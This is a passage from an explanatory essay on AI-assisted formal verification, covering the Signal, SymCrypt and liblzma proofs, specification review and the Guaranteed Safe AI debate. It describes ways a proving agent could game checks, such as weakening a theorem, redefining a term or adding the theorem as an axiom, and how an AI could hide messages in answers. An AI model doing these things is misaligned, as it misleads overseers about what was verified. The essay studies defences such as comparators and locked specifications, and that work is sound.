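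The proofs also make assumptions about the cryptography, which are stronger in symbolic proofs than in computational ones. In a computational proof, the attacker can run any program that finishes in a realistic time. The proof shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, such as a cipher, which cryptographers assume to be sound. A symbolic proof treats the building blocks as perfect, so that nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. The 2005 Wi-Fi proof also assumed perfect encryption, which hid the danger of a repeated counter. EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For an attacker with a future quantum computer, it reports only a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy.

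### Who wrote and reviewed the specification

According to DeepMind's account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, "with human experts reviewing every one". According to the paper, people guided the agent that wrote specifications, while the agents that wrote proofs worked on their own.

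Nobody has to read the proofs, because Lean checks them, but people do have to review the 26,000 trusted lines. A reader of Schneier's blog, asking who would ever read six million lines, noted that a paperback has about 10,000. By that measure, the trusted lines would fill more than two and a half paperbacks, and one wrong line could make a theorem mean something else. Expert reviewers will presumably do better than the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, who approved half of the incorrect postconditions they saw, but reviewing every specification doesn't guarantee that they are all right.

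After writing the proofs, the agents audited them and marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again. One percent of 6.5 million lines would be 65,000, so this figure probably counts something other than the 26,000 trusted lines. How the agents chose the code matters, because a model that picks out doubtful-looking lines may miss an error in a definition, and people will then be less likely to look there. An ordinary program can instead list every definition that affects a theorem's meaning, without relying on judgement.

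The people who know best what Signal promises its users work at Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a short German news item, reports that Signal employees gave feedback on the project's method. That feedback is useful, but it is less than approval of each specification. By contrast, Reid could ask Arm's architects what an ambiguous rule meant and get an authoritative answer.

### Two old bugs put back

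DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined. To test the system, the team put two real bugs, both fixed long ago, back into separate copies of the program. In each case, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. This is much better evidence of a bug than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough at proving.

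The result shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude these two bugs. It also makes vacuity less likely, because if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, no case meets them and no program can violate the theorem.

This test could still miss one kind of contradiction, an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that conflicts with the other trusted lines. With such an axiom, the agents could prove anything, including that the correct program is secure and that the buggy one isn't. A sensible control would be to ask the agents to prove the correct program insecure as well.

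Two bugs are also a small sample, and whoever wrote the specification may have known about both. The bugs violated symbolic theorems, so the test did not exercise the computational ones.

### Finishing a proof by changing the theorem

An agent that cannot prove a theorem may be able to prove a weaker one, and the proof checker will accept it. A function from Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, shows how small the change can be. It is a simplified piece of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, which Windows uses. The function computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329 without actually dividing, because division is slow. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result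 is 1,671. The specification is

x < 2 · 3329 ⇒ result = x mod 3329.

Suppose an agent gets stuck and deletes the "2 ·". For any x below 3,329, the remainder is x, so a function that returned its input unchanged would now satisfy the specification.

In a larger proof, this particular change would probably be caught. If another function passes in numbers up to 6,657, its own proof has to show that they meet the precondition, and that proof now fails. The outermost functions lack this check because the programs that call them are outside the proof. Ho and colleagues therefore ask people to review the theorems about those functions, the formal versions of the cryptographic standards, and the axioms. They don't ask anyone to trust the thousands of intermediate statements, since a wrong one cannot make a false final theorem provable.

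In their workflow, people or agents first translate the standard into Lean. Agents then state a theorem for every function in the Rust code, leaving all the proofs blank, and people review the main theorems before anyone tries to prove them. While proving, agents may not edit specifications, axioms or the program without explicit human approval. The program needs this protection too, because an agent that could rewrite it could make almost any theorem easy to prove.

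Leaving the proofs to agents also helps Ho and colleagues write clearer specifications. They copy each standard into Lean line by line where they can, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They keep a standard's awkward loops even when a simpler formula would shorten the proof, because agents do the extra work. The core specifications are 2,827 lines long, while the standards contain 25,729 lines of text. Ho and colleagues also run the specifications on official test inputs with known outputs, and prove properties that the standards mention, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

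Some SymCrypt code uses special processor instructions, which need their own models. Ho and colleagues wrote these models separately from the proofs that rely on them. Someone who writes a model in the middle of a proof is tempted to assume whatever the proof needs.

Agents can correct their own mistakes even when they can't change the final theorem. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent wrote a false intermediate specification, found a counterexample that the machine confirmed, and corrected the specification. The program and its guarantees to callers did not change. People had written the formal version of the encryption standard and validated it independently.

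### An agent that stopped and asked

A locked specification may be wrong, so agents need a way to object. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes one used in verifying liblzma, the compression library behind the xz file format. The proofs show that 22 decompression functions make no invalid memory accesses and that their results agree with a mathematical model. People write the models and the contracts (each function's preconditions and postconditions) and approve every change to them.

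A proving agent can edit only the file it is working on. It can add helper theorems but cannot change a definition, a theorem statement or a contract. If it concludes that its goal cannot be proved as stated, it must report an exact correction without applying it, explain why no smaller change would be enough, and argue that the correction is true of the C code.

One such report concerned data that arrives in chunks, some compressed and some not. The decoder can run out of input mid-chunk and resume later, so it records which phase comes next. For an uncompressed chunk, the next phase is "copy". An inner decoder handles compressed chunks, and one stage of preparing it is called "sized". An agent needed a guarantee that the inner decoder is never in the "sized" stage when the next phase is "copy", but the statement it had to work with allowed this combination.

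The agent stopped and reported that only the code for compressed chunks puts the inner decoder in the "sized" stage, and that this code never chooses "copy" as the next phase. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved the stronger statement. Agents then had to prove it at nine places in the program.

This approval was less critical than it looks because the statement had to stay true through every round of a loop, like the one in the proof of insertion sort. If the agent had been wrong, the new proofs would have failed. Ho and colleagues would leave such statements to the agents. The liblzma team's stricter rule takes more of people's time, but it keeps the agents from rebuilding many proofs around a bad idea. A proposal to weaken an outer contract would need the reviewer's full attention, because no later proof would reveal a mistake.

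The three projects also start from different sources:

| | Signal | SymCrypt | liblzma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the specification | Security goals | Published standards | Existing C code |
| Who drafts it | Researchers with AI models | People and agents | People, with changes suggested by agents |
| Trusted specifications and models | About 26,000 lines | About 2,800 lines, plus the main theorems | About 9,000 lines |
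| Proofs | About 6.5 million lines | About 125,000 lines | About 257,000 lines |

The line counts are only roughly comparable because the projects use different languages and count different things. The first row matters more for trust. SymCrypt's reviewers can compare each line with a standard that other people wrote. The liblzma models describe what the C code does, so they could repeat its mistakes, though this doesn't affect the proof that the code's memory accesses are valid. Shlyakhtun and colleagues checked the models against recorded runs of the program, which led to six corrections. Signal's reviewers had to decide whether a formula captured a security goal, which is the hardest of these comparisons to make by reading.

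### Comparing the proved theorem with the approved one

The simplest way to protect a specification is to instruct the agent not to change it. *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, instructs its programming agent which lines it may edit and tells it not to change the specification or the theorem. But an agent can misunderstand or ignore an instruction. Shlyakhtun and colleagues found that agents occasionally broke their rules out of confusion, so they enforced the most important rules with scripts that block forbidden actions.

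A comparator checks the finished proof instead of the agent's behaviour. It takes the approved file, in which the theorem still lacks a proof, and the agent's file, which contains one. It has to compare both the theorem's wording and every definition the theorem depends on, including the program. Otherwise, an agent could leave the theorem "sort(x) is a permutation of x" unchanged but redefine "permutation" so that any two lists qualify. The comparator also has to list the axioms the proof uses, because an agent could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one step. The proof checker then checks the proof itself.

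*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) combines an audit of axioms with an independent comparator for some of its tasks. It also points out that even when a Lean check succeeds, the file Lean checked may not be the file people reviewed.

A comparator can flag changes that don't affect a specification's meaning. For example, it reports a difference if an agent replaces "x < 6658" with "x ≤ 6657", although the two are equivalent for whole numbers. Nobody needs to judge such a change by eye if the agent proves that the new specification implies the approved one, because any program that meets the new one also meets the approved one.

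More importantly, a comparator cannot check whether people approved the right theorem. Axiom, a company that builds AI for formal proofs, includes the comparator in its trusted base but still requires people to review the specification. The liblzma proofs show why this review is needed. The library lets some callers supply no input, and the input address may then be null. When it is, the code adds zero to a null address and subtracts one null address from another, and the C standard defines neither operation. Shlyakhtun and colleagues discovered this during the verification and disclosed it. The approved contract for the main decoding function has a precondition that excludes such calls, so the theorem does not cover them. A comparator would confirm only that the agents had proved the approved contract. Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who calls the library with no input and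 on how their compilers handle the undefined operations.

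## Proposals to write a safety specification for AI that acts in the world

The liblzma contracts describe only what happens inside a computer. Some researchers want to specify what an AI system may do to power grids or hospital patients, and to let it act only if there is a proof that it will stay within those limits. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024.

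### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal puts three components between a powerful AI system and the world, as its co-author Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model describes mathematically what would happen if the system carried out a given plan. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the plan against the specification, and the plan can proceed only if the verifier produces a certificate that other people can check.

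For a plan π and a world model W, the guarantee might take the form

P_W(harm | π) ≤ ε.

This means that, according to W, the plan leads to harm with probability at most ε. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who supports the approach, points out that the approach therefore doesn't depend on a 0% failure rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the strength of their guarantees. At levels 8 and 9 of their scale, the verifier proves a firm bound, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. At levels 6 and 7, it proves only that its estimate would settle on a valid bound if the computation ran long enough. A current estimate of 1% may be too low because the computation has not yet found some way for the system to fail. World models and specifications also vary in strength. A world model can be a black box trained on data or a set of equations that people can inspect,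 and a specification can forbid a single dangerous state or try to define safety as a whole.

Ammann would like the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts would then write the models and specifications with AI assistants, which could suggest changes or construct surprising cases that the current draft allows. Ammann doesn't want AI to write world models alone, because it could make mistakes or insert errors deliberately.

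### From a memory address to a patient

The requirement "this program never writes outside its memory" translates into a short formula. Let M(t) be the set of addresses that belong to the program at step t. For every input and every step t,

the program writes to address a at step t ⇒ a ∈ M(t).

Every term in the formula has an exact meaning in the model of the machine, so no doctor or regulator has to judge whether an address is in the set.

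The requirement "this system causes no serious harm to patients" is hard to specify precisely. Suppose the system is an AI that sets insulin doses in a hospital. Too much insulin can cause a seizure within hours, while too little damages the eyes and kidneys over years. If the specification forbids only dangerously low blood sugar, a system that never gives insulin satisfies it. If it also covers the slow damage, someone has to decide which injuries count and for how many years.

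"Causes" is harder to define, because some patients will come to harm whatever the system does. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing:

P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ ε.

For insulin, this baseline is far too lenient. Suppose that 30 in 100 patients would come to serious harm without insulin, and 5 in 100 under a doctor's usual care. A system under which 20 in 100 came to serious harm would easily meet the specification, even though that is four times the rate under usual care. Using usual care as the baseline solves this problem, but usual care differs between hospitals, so someone has to choose which hospital's care to use.

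Someone also has to choose ε and find out whether the system stays below it. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the baseline risk is negligible, a trial would need about 30,000 patients, none of them harmed, to support the claim that the risk is below ε with 95% confidence. When the baseline risk is substantial, the trial also needs a comparison group, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the system. The result applies only to patients like those in the trial. A proof could replace some of this testing, but it would require a world model that predicts how each body responds to insulin, whether patients eat their meals and whether nurses enter the right weight.

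An engineer could write a narrower specification, such as that the pump never delivers more than two units an hour and stops when the sensor reads blood sugar below 4 millimoles per litre. This is nearly as exact as the rule about memory, but it doesn't mention harm, so doctors still have to judge whether these limits protect patients.

### The critics' case

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, makes the general objection that a guarantee of this kind is about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, not the world itself. Dickson's example is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state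 of a complicated system, such as a human body, to make precise predictions. Even with a good proof, a buyer would have trouble confirming that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make its conclusions irrelevant, because computers round numbers and the rounding sometimes causes bugs. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model doesn't help either, because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world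 model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The first of these objections mostly doesn't apply to the proposal. Ammann agrees that large models are intractable but replies that nobody needs to prove anything about their parameters. The verifier checks the plan regardless of what produced it, much as a proof checker checks a proof regardless of how an AI found it. The objection about the world model is much stronger.

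### Ranges instead of exact predictions

Ammann replies that an inexact world model can still be useful, because it can give a range that is certain to contain the truth, an approach known as sound overapproximation. In the notation above, the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε in every world model in a set. If the real world behaves like any model in the set, the guarantee holds.

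Insulin dosing is an example, with invented numbers. A patient's blood sugar is 10 and must not fall below 4. If the model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers it by exactly 2, the verifier permits three units. In a patient whose blood sugar falls by 3 per unit, that dose would lower it to 1, which could be fatal. If the model instead assumes a drop of between 1 and 4 per unit, two units might lower blood sugar to 2, so the verifier permits only one. That dose is safe for both patients, but many people will get less insulin than they need.

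But the range has to include every patient. If one unit lowers glucose by as much as 7 in a few rare patients, it could take them from 10 to 3, so the verifier can never permit any insulin and the guarantee is true but useless. Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in a comment on Ammann's reply, calling it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That seems too strong in general, because engineers set safe limits for bridges and electrical equipment without predicting their behaviour exactly. It is much more plausible for medicine or politics, where a range wide enough to be certain may rule out every useful action.

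A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler system when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful if the guarantee is conditional, because it checks the condition. However, the warning may come too late, for example after the patient has received the insulin.

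### Narrower claims

Supporters also reply by narrowing their claims. Ammann writes that the approach is best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic behaviour, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals' behaviour, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots.

The debate over DNA synthesis shows how the claims to be proved can be narrowed. Synthesis machines build DNA to order, so an AI system or a person with a dangerous design could use one to make a virus. Hatfield-Dodds understood a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require machines to prove their DNA safe for humans, and objected that this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that the proposal was meant only to make machines refuse any sequence not on an approved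 list. Ammann suggests proving something simpler than safety for humans, namely that the virus cannot get into human cells.

| Specification | How to check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA is safe for humans | Predict its effects on the whole body | The definition of "safe" may be incomplete |
| The virus cannot enter human cells | Model how its proteins interact with those on the cell surface | The virus may destroy crops |
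| The DNA is on the approved list | Compare two sequences | The board that approves sequences may make a mistake |

The second check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that a full system built on it is beyond current technology. The third check is feasible as software, though the machine also needs protection against physical tampering. It relies on a board of experts to judge the biology of each sequence without a proof.

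A backup controller also narrows what the verifier has to prove. An AI controller may run a plant as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the plant back to safety. Before each step, the verifier checks about two steps ahead, and if the plant would then be beyond recovery, the simpler controller takes over. This addresses Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods, because short periods are enough here. The method depends on having a backup that works and on knowing which states are recoverable. For a machine, the backup can often be a shutdown, but the method doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as giving an injection.

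Another proposal aims to stop an AI system from hiding a message or a trap in a correct answer. If the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the system can choose only between giving it and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. A sorting specification allows only one answer because each list has only one sorted version, but most practical tasks allow several. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Ammann would limit the amount of information in such cases, but a commenter observes that the time the system takes to answer could also carry a message.

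Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is important. Ammann answers that verified power grids and software would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do. That is a good reason to build them, but limiting damage is a different goal from guaranteeing that the AI system itself does no harm.

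### The world-spec gap

Critics describe a mismatch between a specification and the world, which defenders of formal methods call the world-spec gap. In a comment on Ammann's reply, someone who works on guaranteed safe AI argues that proofs are valuable because they confine errors to this gap and the gap between the world and its model. The commenter compares the approach to a slice of Swiss cheese, a protective layer whose holes other layers must cover, and says this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

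Omohundro puts more weight on proof, arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. But this argument also applies to the specification. An AI system that searches millions of plans for one that meets a specification may find a harmful plan that no one thought to forbid. For this reason, some defenders would verify the software around an AI system, such as the program that isolates it from the rest of a computer, rather than try to specify human values. Such a proof can show that the system has no access to certain files, but not that its advice to a doctor is good.

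### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to show that AI could do useful work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

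ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications, although existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives much less protection if people can obtain equally powerful AI without one.

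Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme still supports theoretical work on world models, and a team studying medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The programme ends in late 2027. It has not yet demonstrated a guarantee about how a powerful AI system will affect the world, and most of its new money is going to software.

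A safety specification is easier to write for software because an attack through a network consists only of bits, so engineers can in principle describe every possible input. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), excludes tricked employees, misconfigured systems and leaks through physical effects such as timing. It gives an estimate that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost falls outside the call's scope.

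The world-spec gap also appears in one suggested project, which would verify the program that decides which devices may connect to one another on a company's private network. The specification allows only authorised devices to find and reach the machines the company's policy permits. The proof would assume that the company gave each identity to the right person. If an administrator gives one to an impostor, the impostor can connect even though the theorem still holds.

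ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of possible attackers may leave out real ones. It therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack each system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to build and verify, the attackers have one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results. The builders must publish their specifications and proofs.

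### From software to harder decisions

Ammann hopes to start with software, then move to computer hardware, devices with embedded software, and eventually decisions in energy, transport and medicine. The first steps are realistic because much of the work carries over. A proof checker works the same way whether a theorem is about a firewall or an insulin pump. AI systems that have learned to prove things about software should also help prove things about controllers, and tools that show people surprising cases can help them review any specification. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help with models and specifications. AI has since improved at both, though its specifications for real software are still often incomplete.

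Engineers need new measurements in each field to show that a world model is accurate. Verifying a firewall provides no evidence about how patients respond to insulin. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their AI systems with the toolkit, because a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. That is true once people have decided exactly which theorem to prove, but the checker cannot detect whether the world model is right.

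Finding mistakes by attack only partly applies to AI that acts in the world. Attackers can spend a week trying to break a copy of a firewall without hurting anyone, and the builders can repair it and let them try again. A hospital cannot test a dosing system on patients this way, and some of the harm would take years to appear. Testing on simulated patients is safer, but a simulation that shares the world model's errors will not reveal those errors.

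People also have to decide afresh in each field how much risk is acceptable. Electrical engineers already have numerical limits for a grid's voltage and frequency, and instruments that measure both continuously, so a grid is a sensible next step after software. For the insulin system, people would first have to agree on a definition of harm, a baseline and a value for ε. ARIA is funding research on how groups with different preferences can make such choices. Ammann suggests that verification of some scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, although two epidemic models can each be consistent and still predict different numbers of deaths.

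## Whether AI drafting moves the trust problem or shrinks it

Hatfield-Dodds objected that adding a world model to a safety proof only moves the problem around. The same objection applies to specifications drafted by AI. People used to have to trust the program, and now they have to trust the draft. The following cases differ in who wrote the specification, what people compared it with and what they still had to trust:

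| Case | Who wrote the specification | What people checked it against | What stayed trusted | What went wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi handshake (2005) | Stanford researchers | The written standard | A model without repeated messages | Devices installed a key twice | Outside researchers reading code |
| IronFleet | Its developers | The code, by proof | The specification and build tools | No rule against running a request twice | Outside researchers |
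| lean-zip | Claude | The code, by proof | Lean's runtime and the archive code | A bug in each | An AI agent run by kirancodes |
| Arm processors | Arm's architects and Reid | Tests, processor designs and rules from the manual | Whatever no test or rule covered | 12 errors | Reid, with a solver |
| Contest problems | AI agents | Official tests and rivals' attacks | The coverage of the tests | The best model failed on 22% | The tests |
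| Erdős problem 124 | Erdős, then a translator into Lean | The wording on a website | That wording | It omitted a hypothesis | Mathematicians surprised by a short proof |
| Python postconditions | An OpenAI model | Programmers' own reading | That reading | Half of the wrong ones passed | Researchers who knew the answers |
| 123 libraries | A tool, from existing fuzz tests | The compiled programs, by proof | Models of the processor and of Linux | The tests call few of the functions | Researchers who counted them |
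| Signal | Researchers and AI models | Expert review and two old bugs | About 26,000 lines | Nothing known | Nobody |
| AI in the physical world | Experts with AI help (planned) | Hired attackers (planned) | The world model | No finished example | Nobody |

Whether a person or an AI wrote the specification explains little in these cases. People, often outsiders, found most of the errors by comparing the specification with something else, such as a program's code, a test or a rule from a manual. The table doesn't show how common errors are, because researchers tend to write about cases where something went wrong. Signal's clean record doesn't mean much yet, because its proofs are new.

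### The argument that trust only moves

The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. A proof is only as good as its specification.
2. Only the people who want the program can finally say whether the specification is right.
3. An AI's draft is one more text that these people must judge.
4. So the judgement remains, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

Much of the trust problem is decades older than AI drafting. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis mainly attacked the proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use the result. Nobody does this with program proofs, which are long and dull, so they concluded that such proofs shouldn't convince anyone. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program. That prediction failed,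 since software now checks the proofs and AI systems write proofs that are millions of lines long.

Their remarks about specifications have held up better. They argued that because a requirement is informal and a program is formal, the step between them must be informal too. They added that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. In practice, developers change each to fit the other whenever something fails. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting on a *Letter to the Editor* written in reply to the paper, says the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions and attacked a view held only by verification's most naive supporters.

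In 1960 an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would probably not have prevented this. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification based on their model of the world would have left it out too.

Smith's other example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Since a proof shows only that two formal texts agree, Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

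The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that only experience can show what a program running on a machine will do, because it is a physical cause. He concluded that no method could guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory. Angry verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* that they had never aimed for an absolute guarantee.

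Barwise's more useful answer, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, is that Fetzer's point applies to all applied mathematics. Geometric proofs are about ideal triangles, and people rely on them for real triangles because the two match closely. Barwise added that models of computers fit better than most models because people built the machines and know how they work. Fetzer's argument therefore shows that the model is always part of the trusted base, but not that proofs are useless.

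### What a proof adds and what people can settle

In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible by noting that any program provably meets a specification that is always true. The refutation is sound, but it also shows that a proof can be worth little when the specification is empty. Even a faithful specification may not prevent harm. egdaylight quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A proof can still be useful when its specification is incomplete, and the crash-freedom proofs are an example.

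Lahiri writes that there is no oracle for a specification other than the user, which is right for an ambiguous request. But outsiders can recognize many errors without knowing what the user intended. For example, if a specification for the smallest number in an array doesn't require the result to be in the array, any competent outsider can see that it is wrong.

The people who want the program may also be poor judges of it. Galois reports that clients hand over a two-slide presentation, or 7,000 pages of prose, as the specification of a giant system. When Galois tells them that the system behaves differently from the specification, they reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed that six months ago. Smith describes a longer chain of interpretation, in which the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and eventually a technician writes a program that reacts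 to a voltage. It is unclear whose intention the program should meet, so somebody has to decide. A draft specification can help by making the choices visible, even if parts of it are wrong.

### Why a draft can be easier to judge than a program

The argument is weakest where it treats an AI's draft as just another text. A specification may be far shorter than the code; for example, two conditions define sorting, however complicated the sorting program is. Lahiri describes AI systems that write class invariants, which are conditions that must always hold for a whole data structure, and says that one good invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

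People can also reuse a specification. A verification project described by the Ethereum Foundation uses a public description of RISC-V, which has its own maintainers, as the final authority on the processor, so the project's reviewers don't have to judge a new one. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates specifications for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. The tool derives each specification from the original program, which the translation must match. A reviewer can judge the generator once instead of every theorem, but a faithful translation will keep any bugs in the original.

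Software can also test a draft specification. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) had an AI write specifications for short programming problems that each came with about ten example inputs and outputs. A program tested each specification on these examples and tried random values and altered versions of the right answer to see whether the specification accepted any wrong outputs. This search assumes that each input has only one right answer.

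One draft specified a function that checks whether a list is a sorted list rotated by some number of places. The draft required the property to hold whenever the function answered "true", but required nothing when it answered "false". The search found that a function could always answer "false" and pass.

Feng and colleagues also probed the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. In one, the search found 13 defects in nine minutes, whereas an AI prover that compared specifications logically took about eight hours. They found defects in 16 of that benchmark's 189 problems and 18 of the other's 161. Only five of their own 188 AI-written specifications departed from the intended meaning, and two of those were just stricter than necessary. The researchers judged the disputed cases themselves, but the first benchmark's authors have accepted 15 of the 16 defects. On these small problems,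 a probed AI draft probably has fewer errors than a specification written by experts.

None of these advantages is certain. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A faithful specification has to include every rate, so it may be about as long as the program. Someone still has to compare each rate with the pay agreement. They also observe that specifications for real systems change daily or even hourly, so one careful review is not enough.

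An AI that drafts the specification and also writes the code may misunderstand the requirement in the same way both times. This is a modern form of the problem behind De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with their tests, which caught only two of the seven faulty specifications that got past an AI judge. Three of the remaining five imposed a false limit, such as a bound on the output that the problem stated only for the input. The same AI had written the test examples, all of which happened to satisfy the false limit.

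### What a second reviewer adds

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose an AI writes 100 specifications, 40 of them wrong, and a reviewer misses 26% of the wrong ones but never rejects a right one. On average, the reviewer accepts 60 right specifications and 10.4 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted specifications (10.4/70.4) are wrong.

If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and makes mistakes independently, only 26% of the 10.4 get through, which is 2.7. The share of wrong specifications falls to 2.7/62.7, or about 4%. In general, if a fraction w of the drafts is wrong and k independent reviewers each miss a fraction m of the wrong ones, the share of wrong specifications among those accepted is

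w·mᵏ / (w·mᵏ + 1 − w).

The formula fails when the reviewers' mistakes are related:

| Reviewers | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% |
| One | 10.4 | 15% |
| Two, independent | 2.7 | 4% |
| Two, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 5.2 | 8% |
| Two who make the same mistakes | 10.4 | 15% |

Adding reviewers doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose that in five of the 40 wrong drafts, the requirement itself misleads everyone, as Erdős's wording did. However many reviewers there were, they would accept those five along with the 60 correct ones, so at least about 8% of the accepted drafts would be wrong.

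These figures only illustrate the role of independence. They aren't estimates of any real system's reliability, because the 40% comes from a study of Lean translations of textbook statements and the 26% comes from an AI judge of Verus specifications.

Agarwal and colleagues published enough numbers to do a similar calculation within one experiment. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own work, 49 of the 359 specifications it accepted, or 14%, were wrong. Adding a second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce that share to about 4%. But at least one judge would then reject 15% of the correct specifications, up from 8% with a single judge, and somebody would have to sort out these false alarms.

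The drafts' error rate also matters, and it depends on what the AI has to translate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was that the system silently corrected small slips, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, which Lean would not compile.

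Overall, 3.5% of the steps were unfaithful, and a reviewer who missed 26% of those would leave an error rate of about 0.9%. Among steps that were incorrect in the original, the same miss rate would leave about 6% unfaithful. The drafts were much less reliable where the original contained a mistake, which is where a faithful draft would be most useful.

### When trust shrinks, moves or grows

AI drafting shrinks the trust problem when it leaves people less to judge than they would have without the draft, and when they have something independent to judge it by. SymCrypt comes close, because its reviewers can compare a fairly short specification with standards that other people wrote. A small program can meet the same conditions if the person who requested it supplies a few expected outputs before seeing the AI's version. The argument is right that some judgement remains in both cases, but there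 is much less of it.

The trust problem moves rather than shrinks when the specification is as long and intricate as the program, or when one model writes the program, the specification and the tests, and a person approves the result by reading it. The reader then has a different text to judge but no better way to judge it. Kleppmann calls the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk", which seems right only if somebody manages it with tests and examples.

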